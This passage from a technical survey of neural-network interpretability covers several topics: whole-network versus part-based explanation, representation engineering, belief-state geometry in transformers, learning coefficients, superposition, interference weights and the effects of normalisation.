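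- Networks are far easier to study than brains. Researchers can copy them, record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly. Park thought that this would speed up research only moderately.
- Predictability comes in degrees. Coarse models extend poorly to new conditions in ecology but fairly well in chemistry, and it is hard to know beforehand which of these networks will resemble.

Irreducibility also limits prediction rather than explanation. Beckage and colleagues themselves say that ecologists can often explain in hindsight what an ecosystem did. A language model produces each token in a fixed number of steps, and running it takes little compute, so researchers seldom need a shortcut to its output. They want to know why it gave that output and what would change it. Park's argument matters more for an AI agent that acts thousands of times and changes its surroundings as it goes.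 In that case, irreducibility limits everyone's predictions, including those of researchers who study the network from the top down.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects more directly to working from the parts up, arguing that understanding every part and how the parts connect doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. A person can know how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for that processor, and how to program and train a neural network on it, and still not know what the trained network is doing. Wentworth argues that if ten thousand researchers were hired to interpret one small circuit each, the central problem would be combining their results, and it would get harder as the circuits got smaller and more numerous.

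The transistor example is extreme because knowing how transistors work reveals nothing about what this particular network has learned. A description such as "detects Texas" is about this network, so it gives researchers more to combine, but the problem remains. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues divided needs about 205 subcomponents for an average token. As a rough estimate, if each description were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all 205 would be right for only about 13% of tokens. Not every error would matter, but researchers can find out which ones do only by putting the descriptions together and testing them, as Cammarata and colleagues did when they rebuilt the curve circuit by hand.

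### Limits on localisation in biology

Biologists have faced the same problem for much longer, and philosophers disagree about what biologists have learned from it. In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2012) define mechanistic explanation by decomposition and localisation, the two strategies that Bechtel and Richardson studied. They argue that neuroscientists have successful explanations that use neither, so philosophers must either broaden the idea of a mechanism to include these explanations or admit that some explanations in biology are not mechanistic. A follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, attributes the failures of decomposition and localisation to living systems' dependence on context and to constraints that come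 from the whole.

Explanations that start from the whole network often describe the shape of its connections. In a small-world network, for example, the neighbours of a node tend to be connected to each other, yet a short path joins almost any two nodes. This pattern helps to explain how fast a disease spreads through a population, and it does so better than any one person's role could.

Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, replies that such cases refute atomism, the view that each part has a fixed function of its own, but not decomposition in general. His example is MT, an area of the brain's visual system that neuroscientists long described as representing motion, until experiments showed that it also represents depth. In one study, 94% of its cells responded selectively to both, so the area could not be divided into a motion part and a depth part. Burnston thinks neuroscientists can still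 decompose the brain if they can say what each area does in a given context, and if different areas change their functions in different ways as the context changes.

He also describes how the brain might make such switches. The same cells can fire at the same rate for light and dark stimuli but send distinguishable signals by firing at different points in a background electrical rhythm. Other areas can then respond to one signal and not the other. The linking-verb subcomponent in the language model also depends on context, but in a simpler way.

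Burnston's position allows decomposition even when parts interact a good deal, but it could make decomposition too easy. If a part had a different function on nearly every input, a list of its functions by context would be about as long as a list of the inputs. So there have to be few contexts, and researchers have to be able to recognise a new one before seeing what the part does in it. Neuroscientists can do this for MT, whose depth function stays the same whether or not the stimulus moves.

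In *Cognitive Operations in Dynamically Active Brains*, the philosopher William Bechtel also treats brain regions as specialised but connected parts. He describes the brain as a small-world network, in which local clustering produces the specialised regions and long-range connections link them. This global pattern can therefore help explain why the brain has specialised parts, although some philosophers count it against decomposition.

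Kästner and Crook share the holists' aim but not their method. They object that explainable AI has developed many separate techniques for answering narrow questions. One technique, LIME, fits a simple linear model around a single decision to show which parts of the input mattered most. Another finds the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision, which is useful to someone whose loan application was rejected. Neither shows how the whole system turns inputs into outputs, and Kästner and Crook doubt that anyone could work this out by collecting such results. They compare this with EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity but cannot reveal its structure.

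Kästner and Crook recommend copying the life sciences, where researchers decompose a behaviour, intervene on the parts and refine their account as results come in. They call the resulting account holistic because it covers the system's whole organisation, although researchers reach it by decomposition. Their reasons are partly practical, since nobody can test a system on every possible input and people who deploy it in dangerous settings need to anticipate what it will do on new ones.

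They say that whether networks can be decomposed is a matter of degree, and that only a serious attempt will settle it. Their main evidence is the curve circuit, which has more than 50,000 parameters but can be described in a few sentences. It's a good example, but it comes from the early layers of an image classifier, where parts are probably easiest to find.

### Representation engineering

The most widely used top-down method for language models does not address how a network is built up from parts. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, draw inspiration from neuroscience, where what they call the Sherringtonian view attributes thinking to connections between individual neurons, and the Hopfieldian view attributes it to patterns of activity across whole populations. They adopt the Hopfieldian view and treat those patterns as the basic unit of study.

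*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides the method into reading a representation and using it for control. To find a direction for honesty, say, a researcher would go through these steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that are alike except for the property of interest. One of each pair could tell the model to answer honestly and the other dishonestly. Zou and colleagues found that between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.
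2. Run the model on both and record its activations at the same layer and token, giving $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ for pair $i$.
3. Subtract one from the other, and reverse the sign of every second difference: $d_i=(-1)^i(a_i^+-a_i^-)$.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. This direction is the *reading vector*, $v$.

The change of sign in the third step matters because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average. If all the differences pointed the same way, this would remove the shared direction the researcher is looking for. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2). Reversing the second gives (−2, 0.2). The average is then (0, 0.2), and subtracting it leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so $v$ is (1, 0). The analysis doesn't determine which direction along this line corresponds to honesty, so the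 researcher needs a few labelled examples to decide.

To read the property in a new text with activations $R$, the researcher calculates the dot product $R\cdot v$. To steer the model, the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of $v$, or removes the property by projection:

$$R'=R-\frac{R\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

If $R$ is (1.5, 4), the reading is 1.5, adding $2v$ gives (3.5, 4), and projection gives (0, 4).

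A fixed vector pushes every input the same way, which Zou and colleagues regard as a weakness. They had more success with a *contrast vector*, which they calculate for each input by running the model on it with each of the two prompts. They also trained small additions to the weights that have a similar effect without the extra runs.

They acknowledge that a reading that matches the property shows only a correlation, so they list three further kinds of experiment: changing the activity along the direction to see whether behaviour changes, removing it to see whether the ability is lost, and restoring it to see whether the ability returns. The directions do carry information. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, choosing answers by their truthfulness readings gave the right answer 57–61% of the time, averaged over three sizes of one model, against 32% for the usual way of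 scoring the model's own answers.

Zou and colleagues also argue that circuits probably couldn't fully explain a neural network even in principle. They cite studies in which networks kept working after researchers removed entire layers, and Hendrycks and Hiscott take the same finding as a sign that organisation matters more than individual components. But if the behaviour of every part depended closely on all the others, removing a layer should do great damage. We would expect networks to keep working if layers made small, fairly independent contributions, or if several circuits did the same job. The finding does count against the idea that each function has one indispensable place, but few people who study circuits need that idea.

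### Whether a direction is itself a part

One objection to representation engineering is that it ends up with the same thing as the methods it rejects. A reading vector and a sparse autoencoder feature are both directions in activation space, each a pattern across many neurons. Zou and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, but Kästner and Crook count it as a branch of that field.

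The reply is largely right about what the two methods find. Someone who reads honesty from one direction, or steers a model along it, treats honesty as something they can describe and change without tracking the rest of the network. If the network were integrated in the strongest sense, a direction taken from a few dozen prompts should be of little use on new prompts.

However, people who use the two methods expect different things of that direction. Those who train sparse autoencoders usually hope that each feature is a basic unit and that the features together account for most of the network's activity. Those who use a reading vector don't need either to be true. The vector might be the sum of fifty narrower features and still work as a summary of them.

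The vector also depends on the prompts. If every honest prompt in the set were also polite, the vector would mix honesty with politeness, and steering with it would change both. To separate them, the researcher needs examples in which one varies without the other. Parameter decomposition has the same requirement, as Sharkey said of the steering wheel and the speedometer. Working from the top down therefore doesn't avoid the question of where one part ends and another begins.

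Effects are also harder to attribute to individual directions. When Zou and colleagues changed several layers at once, changes in earlier layers carried through to later ones and weakened the effect of the precalculated contrast vectors. They had to work from the earliest layer onward, recalculating each layer's vector after changing the one before it. Hewitt's pairs of steering vectors are a more extreme case, since their sums produced unrelated behaviour. A direction can therefore be easy to describe and useful for control even though the size of its effect depends on what else is happening in the network.

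The analogies with weather and brains don't support doing without parts either. Weather services don't track molecules, but they divide the atmosphere into a grid of cells and calculate how neighbouring cells affect the air in each one. Neuroscientists explain vision partly through brain areas like MT. Both sciences succeeded by finding parts of a suitable size, which matches the advice Hendrycks and Hiscott take from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann to work at the level with the most regularities.

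The grid cells are useful because a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature, humidity and wind, are enough to predict their own values a short time later, so a forecaster can ignore the molecules. With reading vectors, a researcher can measure honesty, emotion and the model's estimate of risk at every token, but the method doesn't yet include a rule for calculating how these quantities will affect each other at the next token. Without such a rule, the rest of the network's activity could still change any of them at any time.

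## The case for a mathematical account of whole internal states

If a text comes from a known random process, researchers can use probability theory to work out in advance what a perfect predictor has to keep track of and how to revise it after every token. Some researchers therefore derive the structure of a network's whole internal state from the data first, and only then look for parts in it.

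### Belief states

Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats these three steps forever. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which step comes next. The machine is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. A *belief state* is the probability an ideal observer would give to each hidden state after seeing the tokens so far.

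At first, each of the three steps has a probability of 1/3 of coming next. Then the reader sees a 1. The step that always prints 1 is twice as likely to have produced it as the random step, which prints 1 half the time. The random step therefore comes next with probability 2/3, and the step that prints 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is also a 1, the random step must have printed it, so the reader can be certain that a 0 will follow.

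In general, let $\eta$ be the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities. Let $T^{(x)}$ be a table with the probability of emitting token $x$ while moving from each hidden state to each other one. After the observer sees $x$, the new belief state is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

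A belief state can contain more than a prediction of the next token. Someone who has just started reading gives 0 and 1 equal chances. So does someone who has read 0 and then 1, because the random digit must come next. But the second reader also knows that a 0 will follow the random digit. A network trained only to predict the next token still has to distinguish these two situations, because the difference will affect its prediction one token later.

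### A shape predicted in advance

Three probabilities that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each possible text gives the ideal observer a set of probabilities, and therefore a point in the triangle. Researchers can calculate the shape these points form before training a network.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, chose a process with three hidden states whose belief states, the probabilities of each hidden state given the output so far, form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They trained a small transformer on the process's output, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal and also worked on inputs they had not used to fit it. When they shuffled which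 belief state went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Another process emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (0.31). No single layer contained the whole shape formed by the belief states, but the activations of all the layers together did.

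A perfect predictor must contain this information somewhere, but a linear map may not be able to recover it. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. The linear representation is therefore a discovery about trained networks and doesn't follow from the theory. The experiments didn't establish how the networks calculate each new belief state.

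Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained similar networks for ten times as long. The error in recovering belief states fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. In one network trained ten times longer still, the error eventually rose and began to level off. A finite transformer cannot calculate these belief states exactly, so training may be leading to a nearby approximation.

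### How many dimensions separate parts need

The number of dimensions in this shape depends on whether the network can track parts of the process separately. Suppose three processes run side by side, each with three hidden states. Together they have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 joint states, so a joint belief state consists of 27 probabilities. Since these sum to 1, only 26 can vary freely, which gives 26 dimensions. A network that tracks each process separately needs only two free numbers for each, or six dimensions in all.

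For processes with $d_1, d_2, \dots$ hidden states, the two counts are

$$\text{joint: } (d_1 \times d_2 \times \dots) - 1, \qquad \text{factored: } (d_1-1)+(d_2-1)+\dots$$

With ten three-state processes, the joint representation needs 59,048 dimensions and the factored one 20.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, explain when the smaller representation loses no information. The processes must be *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the observer has seen a token, it can update its belief about each process without reference to the others. The probability of any joint state is then the product of the separate probabilities, so the six numbers determine all 27. One process can still influence another, as long as the observed tokens account for the influence.

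Noise can break this condition. Suppose two processes can each be on or off, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each token reveals both states, but half the time a random token replaces the true one. After a token that indicates "both on", the probability that both are on is 5/8, and each other combination has a probability of 1/8. Each process is therefore on with probability 3/4, but multiplying these probabilities gives 9/16, which is less than 5/8. The two are linked because if the first process is on, the token is more likely to be genuine, so the second is more likely to be on too. A network that tracks the processes separately cannot represent this dependence.

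Ordinary words create such links too. Before reading a text, one might treat its language and topic as independent. The word "chat" makes it likely that the text is either in French and about a cat or in English and about a conversation. Separate beliefs about language and topic cannot express this link.

### What trained networks do

To find out whether networks learn a joint or a factored representation, Shai and colleagues ran five processes at once and gave each of the 432 combinations of their outputs its own token. Nothing in a token showed that it came from five sources. The joint representation would need 242 dimensions, and the factored one would need 10.

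After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream, whereas the joint representation would have needed about 135. Networks with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint representation, gave similar results. The researchers then varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed. The activations for the five processes took up 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so their subspaces overlapped only slightly. The results were also similar when the processes influenced one another in a chain that kept them conditionally independent.

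The output layer may be partly responsible. When the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of five probabilities, so the log probability is a sum of five terms. Transformers compute token scores by applying a linear map to the final residual stream, and such a map can use the terms most easily when they are separate.

The researchers also added noise by replacing some tokens at random. At every noise level, the networks compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The activations stayed near ten dimensions with up to 5% noise, but with more noise they later spread into additional dimensions, which improved the networks' predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in tendency to factor, even when doing so makes their predictions less accurate. Another possibility is that tracking each process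 separately provides most of the reduction in error, and that networks learn whatever reduces error most before they learn corrections.

The data limit how separable an accurate network can be. If the sources of a text are conditionally independent, the network can represent them in separate subspaces without losing accuracy. If they aren't, separating them perfectly reduces accuracy, and longer training tends to mix them. Some researchers think training often entangles representations more than the data require.

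The researchers measured the subspaces but did not edit them, so all of this is evidence only about separate description. It also suggests that the natural part is sometimes a subspace rather than a single direction. The corners of a triangle lie 120 degrees apart when seen from its centre, as do the three features in the earlier example of a sparse autoencoder. The overlap in that example was interference caused by having too few dimensions. Here it reflects the fact that the three probabilities must sum to 1, so that raising one lowers the others, and adding dimensions would not remove it.

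The theory of belief states predicts how many dimensions a network will use, which texts should put it in the same internal state, and where the next token should move that state. Experiments could disprove each of these predictions, none of which follows from a list of features. But deriving them requires knowing the hidden states of the process that generates the data, and nobody can write these down for ordinary English. By 2024, Shai and colleagues had tested only processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They expected the full belief state for natural language to need more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a language model could contain only a compressed version.

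### Closer to real language models

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding a known hidden variable to ordinary prose. The variable had eight values arranged in a ring, and at each token it had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbouring value. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated feature directions, depending on the variable's current value. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on these documents.

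A linear map from the new model's activations recovered the belief state with an R² of 0.49. A control model reached 0.41 on the same documents, although it had trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other value at random. Most of the fit therefore doesn't depend on having learned the ring. The arrangement of the eight values is better evidence that the new model learned it. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each value and tested all 2,520 possible ring orders, and the true order fitted best. The true order did not stand out in the control models. The ring explained only 38% of the variation among the eight averages, so other properties of the text also affected the arrangement.

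In *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Goodfire studied Llama-3.2-1B, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its predictions roughly matched the bell curve's average and spread. The model's internal states for different averages lay along a curved line.

Sarfati and colleagues tried to raise the model's estimate of the average from 300 to 500 by moving its activations in a straight line towards the states for 700. The average changed as intended, but the predicted spread became much too large because the straight line left the curve. When they followed the curve, the spread stayed closer to its proper value. Someone who knew only a direction for "higher average" would have had no reason to expect the spread to change.

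In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, on ordinary web text. The hidden states behind such text are unknown, so Levinson searched for groups of sparse autoencoder features whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, and found 13 candidates. A group could fill such a shape without representing probabilities, so the main test was whether position inside the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples. Levinson reports that none of three randomly assembled groups passed, though a table caption in the paper lists one as passing.

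Levinson could not describe the corners of four of the five groups reliably enough to test them by steering. The fifth seems to distinguish first, second and third person. Its steering score was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best random group, but it had passed the prediction test only near the corners, where a single feature should do best. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is too weak to show that large language models organise their activations around belief states.

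### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is another whole-network theory. It studies the loss landscape, which gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights. Its central quantity measures how much freedom the weights have near the trained solution.

Let $\epsilon$ be the amount by which the loss may exceed its value at that solution. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume of nearby weight settings that stay within it. Apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor, the volume shrinks in proportion to

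$$\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*. A low value means that there are many ways to change the weights without making the network worse. The table shows three landscapes with two weights, $u$ and $v$.

| Extra loss | Region where it is below $\epsilon$ | Area when $\epsilon$ falls 100-fold | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | disc | falls 100-fold | 1 |
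| $u^4+v^2$ | elongated oval | falls about 32-fold | 3/4 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | strip | falls 10-fold | 1/2 |

In the first landscape, the data determine both weights, and each contributes 1/2. In the second, the loss rises slowly along $u$, which contributes only 1/4. In the third, one weight can rise while the other falls by the same amount, so there is only one constraint.

The third landscape also shows why a coefficient for the whole can differ from the sum of coefficients for its parts. The coefficient is 1/2 for $u$ with $v$ fixed and 1/2 for $v$ with $u$ fixed. These add up to 1, twice the joint value, because each calculation excludes compensating changes in the other weight.

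In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect the theory of neural networks to consist largely of laws about coarse quantities and how they change during training. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each field to help the other.

### From the whole landscape to one component

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, calculated coefficients for single attention heads. They varied only one head's weights and held every other weight in the network at its trained value. A head's coefficient therefore describes that head within a particular network and could change if the rest of the network changed.

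In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, heads of the same type had similar coefficients throughout training. By the end, second-layer heads that implemented simple algorithms, such as induction, had low coefficients, while those that had memorised many common phrases had high ones. Two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on general text but different ones when the researchers measured the loss on computer code. This suggested that one head had specialised in code, and ablating the heads supported this. Wang and colleagues caution that nobody knows the true coefficients of such models, so they trust the order of the estimates more than the values.

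Later work measures how components respond to changes in the data. *Structural Inference* (2025) defines a component's *susceptibility*, which is roughly the rate at which its learning coefficient changes when some kind of text becomes slightly more common. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) calculates the susceptibility of each of the 16 heads in a 3-million-parameter model to each token in its context. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports that, in a model of that size, the method had matched repeated patterns in the text with the heads of the induction circuit. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the procedure to change how the induction circuit forms. It uses susceptibilities to choose which tokens to emphasise in training, a choice that a list of features from a finished network would not inform.

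Researchers have estimated learning coefficients and related quantities in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and in a 9-billion-parameter model that scores text. But without an independent account of what the components did, they couldn't check whether the coefficients matched the components' roles. Ji, Wang and Sun made this check in Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They first used ablation and other interventions to find a circuit of 26 components that helps the model close nested brackets. They then studied the loss landscape around all 144 heads and MLPs at 154 points in training.

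At the end of training, components with higher estimated coefficients tended to have larger ablation effects on the bracket task (a rank correlation of 0.64). On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

Ji and colleagues also tracked the curvature of the loss landscape, meaning how steeply the loss rises when a component's weights change slightly. From one point in training to the next, changes in a component's curvature had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect. The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they compared each component's curvature with the typical ablation effect across the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a trend that all the components share.

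A count of how many directions the data constrain was more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the growing effect of the bracket circuit (0.09), because those components gained influence along directions that were already constrained, which does not raise the count. The measure that tracked ablation best (0.97) was how much slightly rescaling a component's output changes the predictions. Such rescaling is close to a mild ablation, so this result does little to show that the geometry of the landscape can replace experiments on the parts.

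## How shared width and normalisation tie parts together

Both training and the transformer's design make a network's parts depend on each other. Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, which has a limited number of dimensions. Normalisation and softmax rescale each contribution according to the size of the others. Even parts with separate functions would therefore affect one another, and researchers can calculate or measure how much.

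### More features than dimensions

In a space of $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can all be at right angles to each other. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they are the same. For $m$ directions, where $m$ is at least $d$, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, give a standard lower limit on the largest overlap, ignoring its sign:

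$$\max_{i\neq j}|w_i\cdot w_j|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

For three directions in a plane, the limit is 0.5. Directions 120 degrees apart reach it exactly.

The formula comes from putting all the overlaps in an $m \times m$ table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to $m$. The table has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, which also sum to $m$. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries, and this sum is smallest when $d$ eigenvalues each equal $m/d$, which gives $m^2/d$. Subtracting $m$ for the diagonal and dividing by the $m(m-1)$ other entries gives $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$. The average squared off-diagonal overlap is at least this value, so the largest off-diagonal overlap is at least its square root.

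As $m$ grows, the limit approaches $1/\sqrt d$. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.012 for 10,000 directions and never rises above 0.016. Liu and colleagues checked the output matrices of four families of language models, treating each token as a feature, and found that the average squared overlap was roughly proportional to $1/d$. Random directions would give the same result, so we can't tell from it whether training arranged the overlaps well.

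Small overlaps can still add up. If $k$ features are active with strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the typical interference with another feature is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions, that is 0.16 for 100 active features and 0.49 for 1,000.

Elhage and colleagues built their toy model of superposition in 2022 to find out when a network would accept this interference. Its input $x$ is a list of feature strengths, each of which is usually zero. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into fewer numbers, and the model then tries to recover the original:

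$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance $I_i$. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum penalises leaving features out, and the second penalises overlap. Under this loss, a model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU and one feature active at full strength, the penalty for overlap becomes $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2$. Negative overlaps are no longer penalised, and a negative $b_j$ can cancel small positive ones.

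Suppose two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. If only the first is active, with strength 0.8, the model stores 0.8. Measuring along the two directions gives 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so both readings are right. If the features are active together, with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, the model stores 0.3. The readings are then 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong.

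If two features are each independently active on 10% of inputs, they collide, meaning both are active at once, on 1% of inputs. If each is active on 1%, they collide on only 0.01%. Leaving out the second feature would cause an error every time it was active, so sharing works better the rarer the features are. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the general rule that the chance of one feature being active without the other grows in proportion to how common the features are, while the chance of both being active grows with the square.

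Elhage and colleagues trained the model to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The largest overlap in the pentagon is 0.81 in size, well above the lower limit of 0.61 for five directions in a plane. But that overlap is negative, so it does little harm, and the positive overlaps are only 0.31.

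Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied models with 10,000 features. Models below a critical width left some features out completely, even when all features were equally common, while wider models represented every feature. The critical width grows roughly in proportion to $k\ln(m/k)$, where $m$ is the total number of features and $k$ is the average number active at once. When $k$ is 50, doubling it raises the critical width by about 74%, but doubling $m$ raises it by only 13%. Width therefore limits how many features a network can use at once much more than how many it can store.

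Overlap also affects editing, because deleting one direction from the stream removes part of every direction that overlaps it. With three directions in a plane, deleting one removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the others. With typical overlaps in 4,096 dimensions, the loss is about 0.02%. Some pairs of features overlap much more than that, but the average is too small to stop researchers changing one feature at a time. (Cammarata denies that superposition explains why neurons look mixed, but the limit on overlap applies to the residual stream either way.)

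### Connections that nobody needs

Connections between features are harder to keep separate than the features themselves because there are many more of them. A connection's strength is the dot product of one feature's output direction and a later feature's input direction. Suppose three later features respond to directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and an earlier feature should activate only the first. If the earlier feature adds (1, 0), the first feature's direction, to the residual stream, the strengths are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. No vector can give 1, 0 and 0, because the three directions sum to zero, so the strengths must too.

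In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied unwanted connections like these, which they call interference weights. They say they developed attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid these weights. The same crowding affects whole circuits. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) points out that a network could hold only a limited number of circuits if each had to use its own direction in parameter space, at right angles to all the others.

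In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson measured interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has 2.9 million weights, a 256-dimensional residual stream and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This gave 331 million connections, more than 100 times the number of original weights.

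They scored every connection for effectiveness, an estimate of how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a connection of strength $w$ to the score of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source, $p_j$ is the token's probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. Suppose the source has activity 1. A connection of strength 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.0002. One of strength 1 to a token with probability 0.5 scores 0.125, more than 600 times as much.

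They also measured helpfulness, the average rise in loss from removing a connection. This takes much more computation, so they did it only for the connections in their worked examples and for random samples. Most connections help on some tokens and hurt on others. For example, if a connection raises a token's probability from 0.27 to 0.5, it helps overall only if that token comes next more than 38% of the time.

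The paper's main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect it has on the output is harmful. But it is about 1,000 times less effective than the best connections from "IN", because other paths lower the score of "utions". Of the model's three main paths, the direct path most favours " Mrs", the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION", but the model predicts "E" because all three give it a fairly high score.

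Read out of context, the strongest connections would often be misleading in this way. For example, one feature active at the ends of French words has its strongest connections to Arabic script. But strong connections can also make sense. Those of a feature for Chinese text mostly promote pieces of Chinese characters. Effectiveness is a better guide than strength. In a sample of 1,111 connections, the most effective were nearly all helpful, and the best were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

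Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But removing 85% still leaves about 50 million connections in a one-layer model. From a larger random sample, they estimated that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the connections, or 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of weights in the original model. They doubt that any better way of ranking these connections would help much, and think researchers need a better set of features instead.

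A stream of 256 dimensions probably exaggerates the problem, since the typical overlap is about 0.06, four times as large as in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. But large models also have far more features to connect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections were never used in millions of tokens of text.

Interference weights are the most serious obstacle that limited width creates to a general account of a network. Researchers can use data to filter them out, but the account then holds only for text like that data. The "utions" connection, for example, is still in the model, and an unusual enough prompt might make it matter.

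### Normalisation

Normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer, would tie components together even if the stream had unlimited width. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use a version called RMSNorm, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a list of learned multipliers, one for each coordinate. Suppose all the multipliers are 1 and two components add 3 and 4 to the stream on separate axes. The root mean square of (3, 4) is 3.54, so the first coordinate becomes 0.85. If a researcher removes the second component, the root mean square of (3, 0) is 2.12, and the first coordinate becomes 1.41. The first component did exactly the same thing in both cases, but the next layer received a much larger value from it.

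Researchers usually deal with this by freezing the scale at its value from a normal run, as in attribution graphs. Contributions to the output then add up exactly, but the calculation no longer shows what would happen if a component were missing. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error for each attention head in GPT-2 Small. They compared the head's frozen-scale contribution to the right token's score with the real change in that score when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the real effect.

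Even a slight change in scale can cause an error this large, because it affects everything in the stream. Suppose a head contributes 0.4 to a score and everything else contributes 40. If removing the head makes the rest 0.5% larger, or 40.2, the score falls by only 0.2, half of what the frozen calculation gives. The 49% may overstate the problem, though, because it concerns raw scores, where a shift that is the same for every token counts as an error even though it doesn't change the probabilities.

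Baroni and colleagues then removed normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the changing divisor with a fixed average, one normalisation layer at a time, and trained the model briefly after each step. Removing it everywhere at once ruined the model. On a filtered collection of general text, the final models had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best version with normalisation. The frozen calculation is exact for these models because they have no changing scale to ignore.

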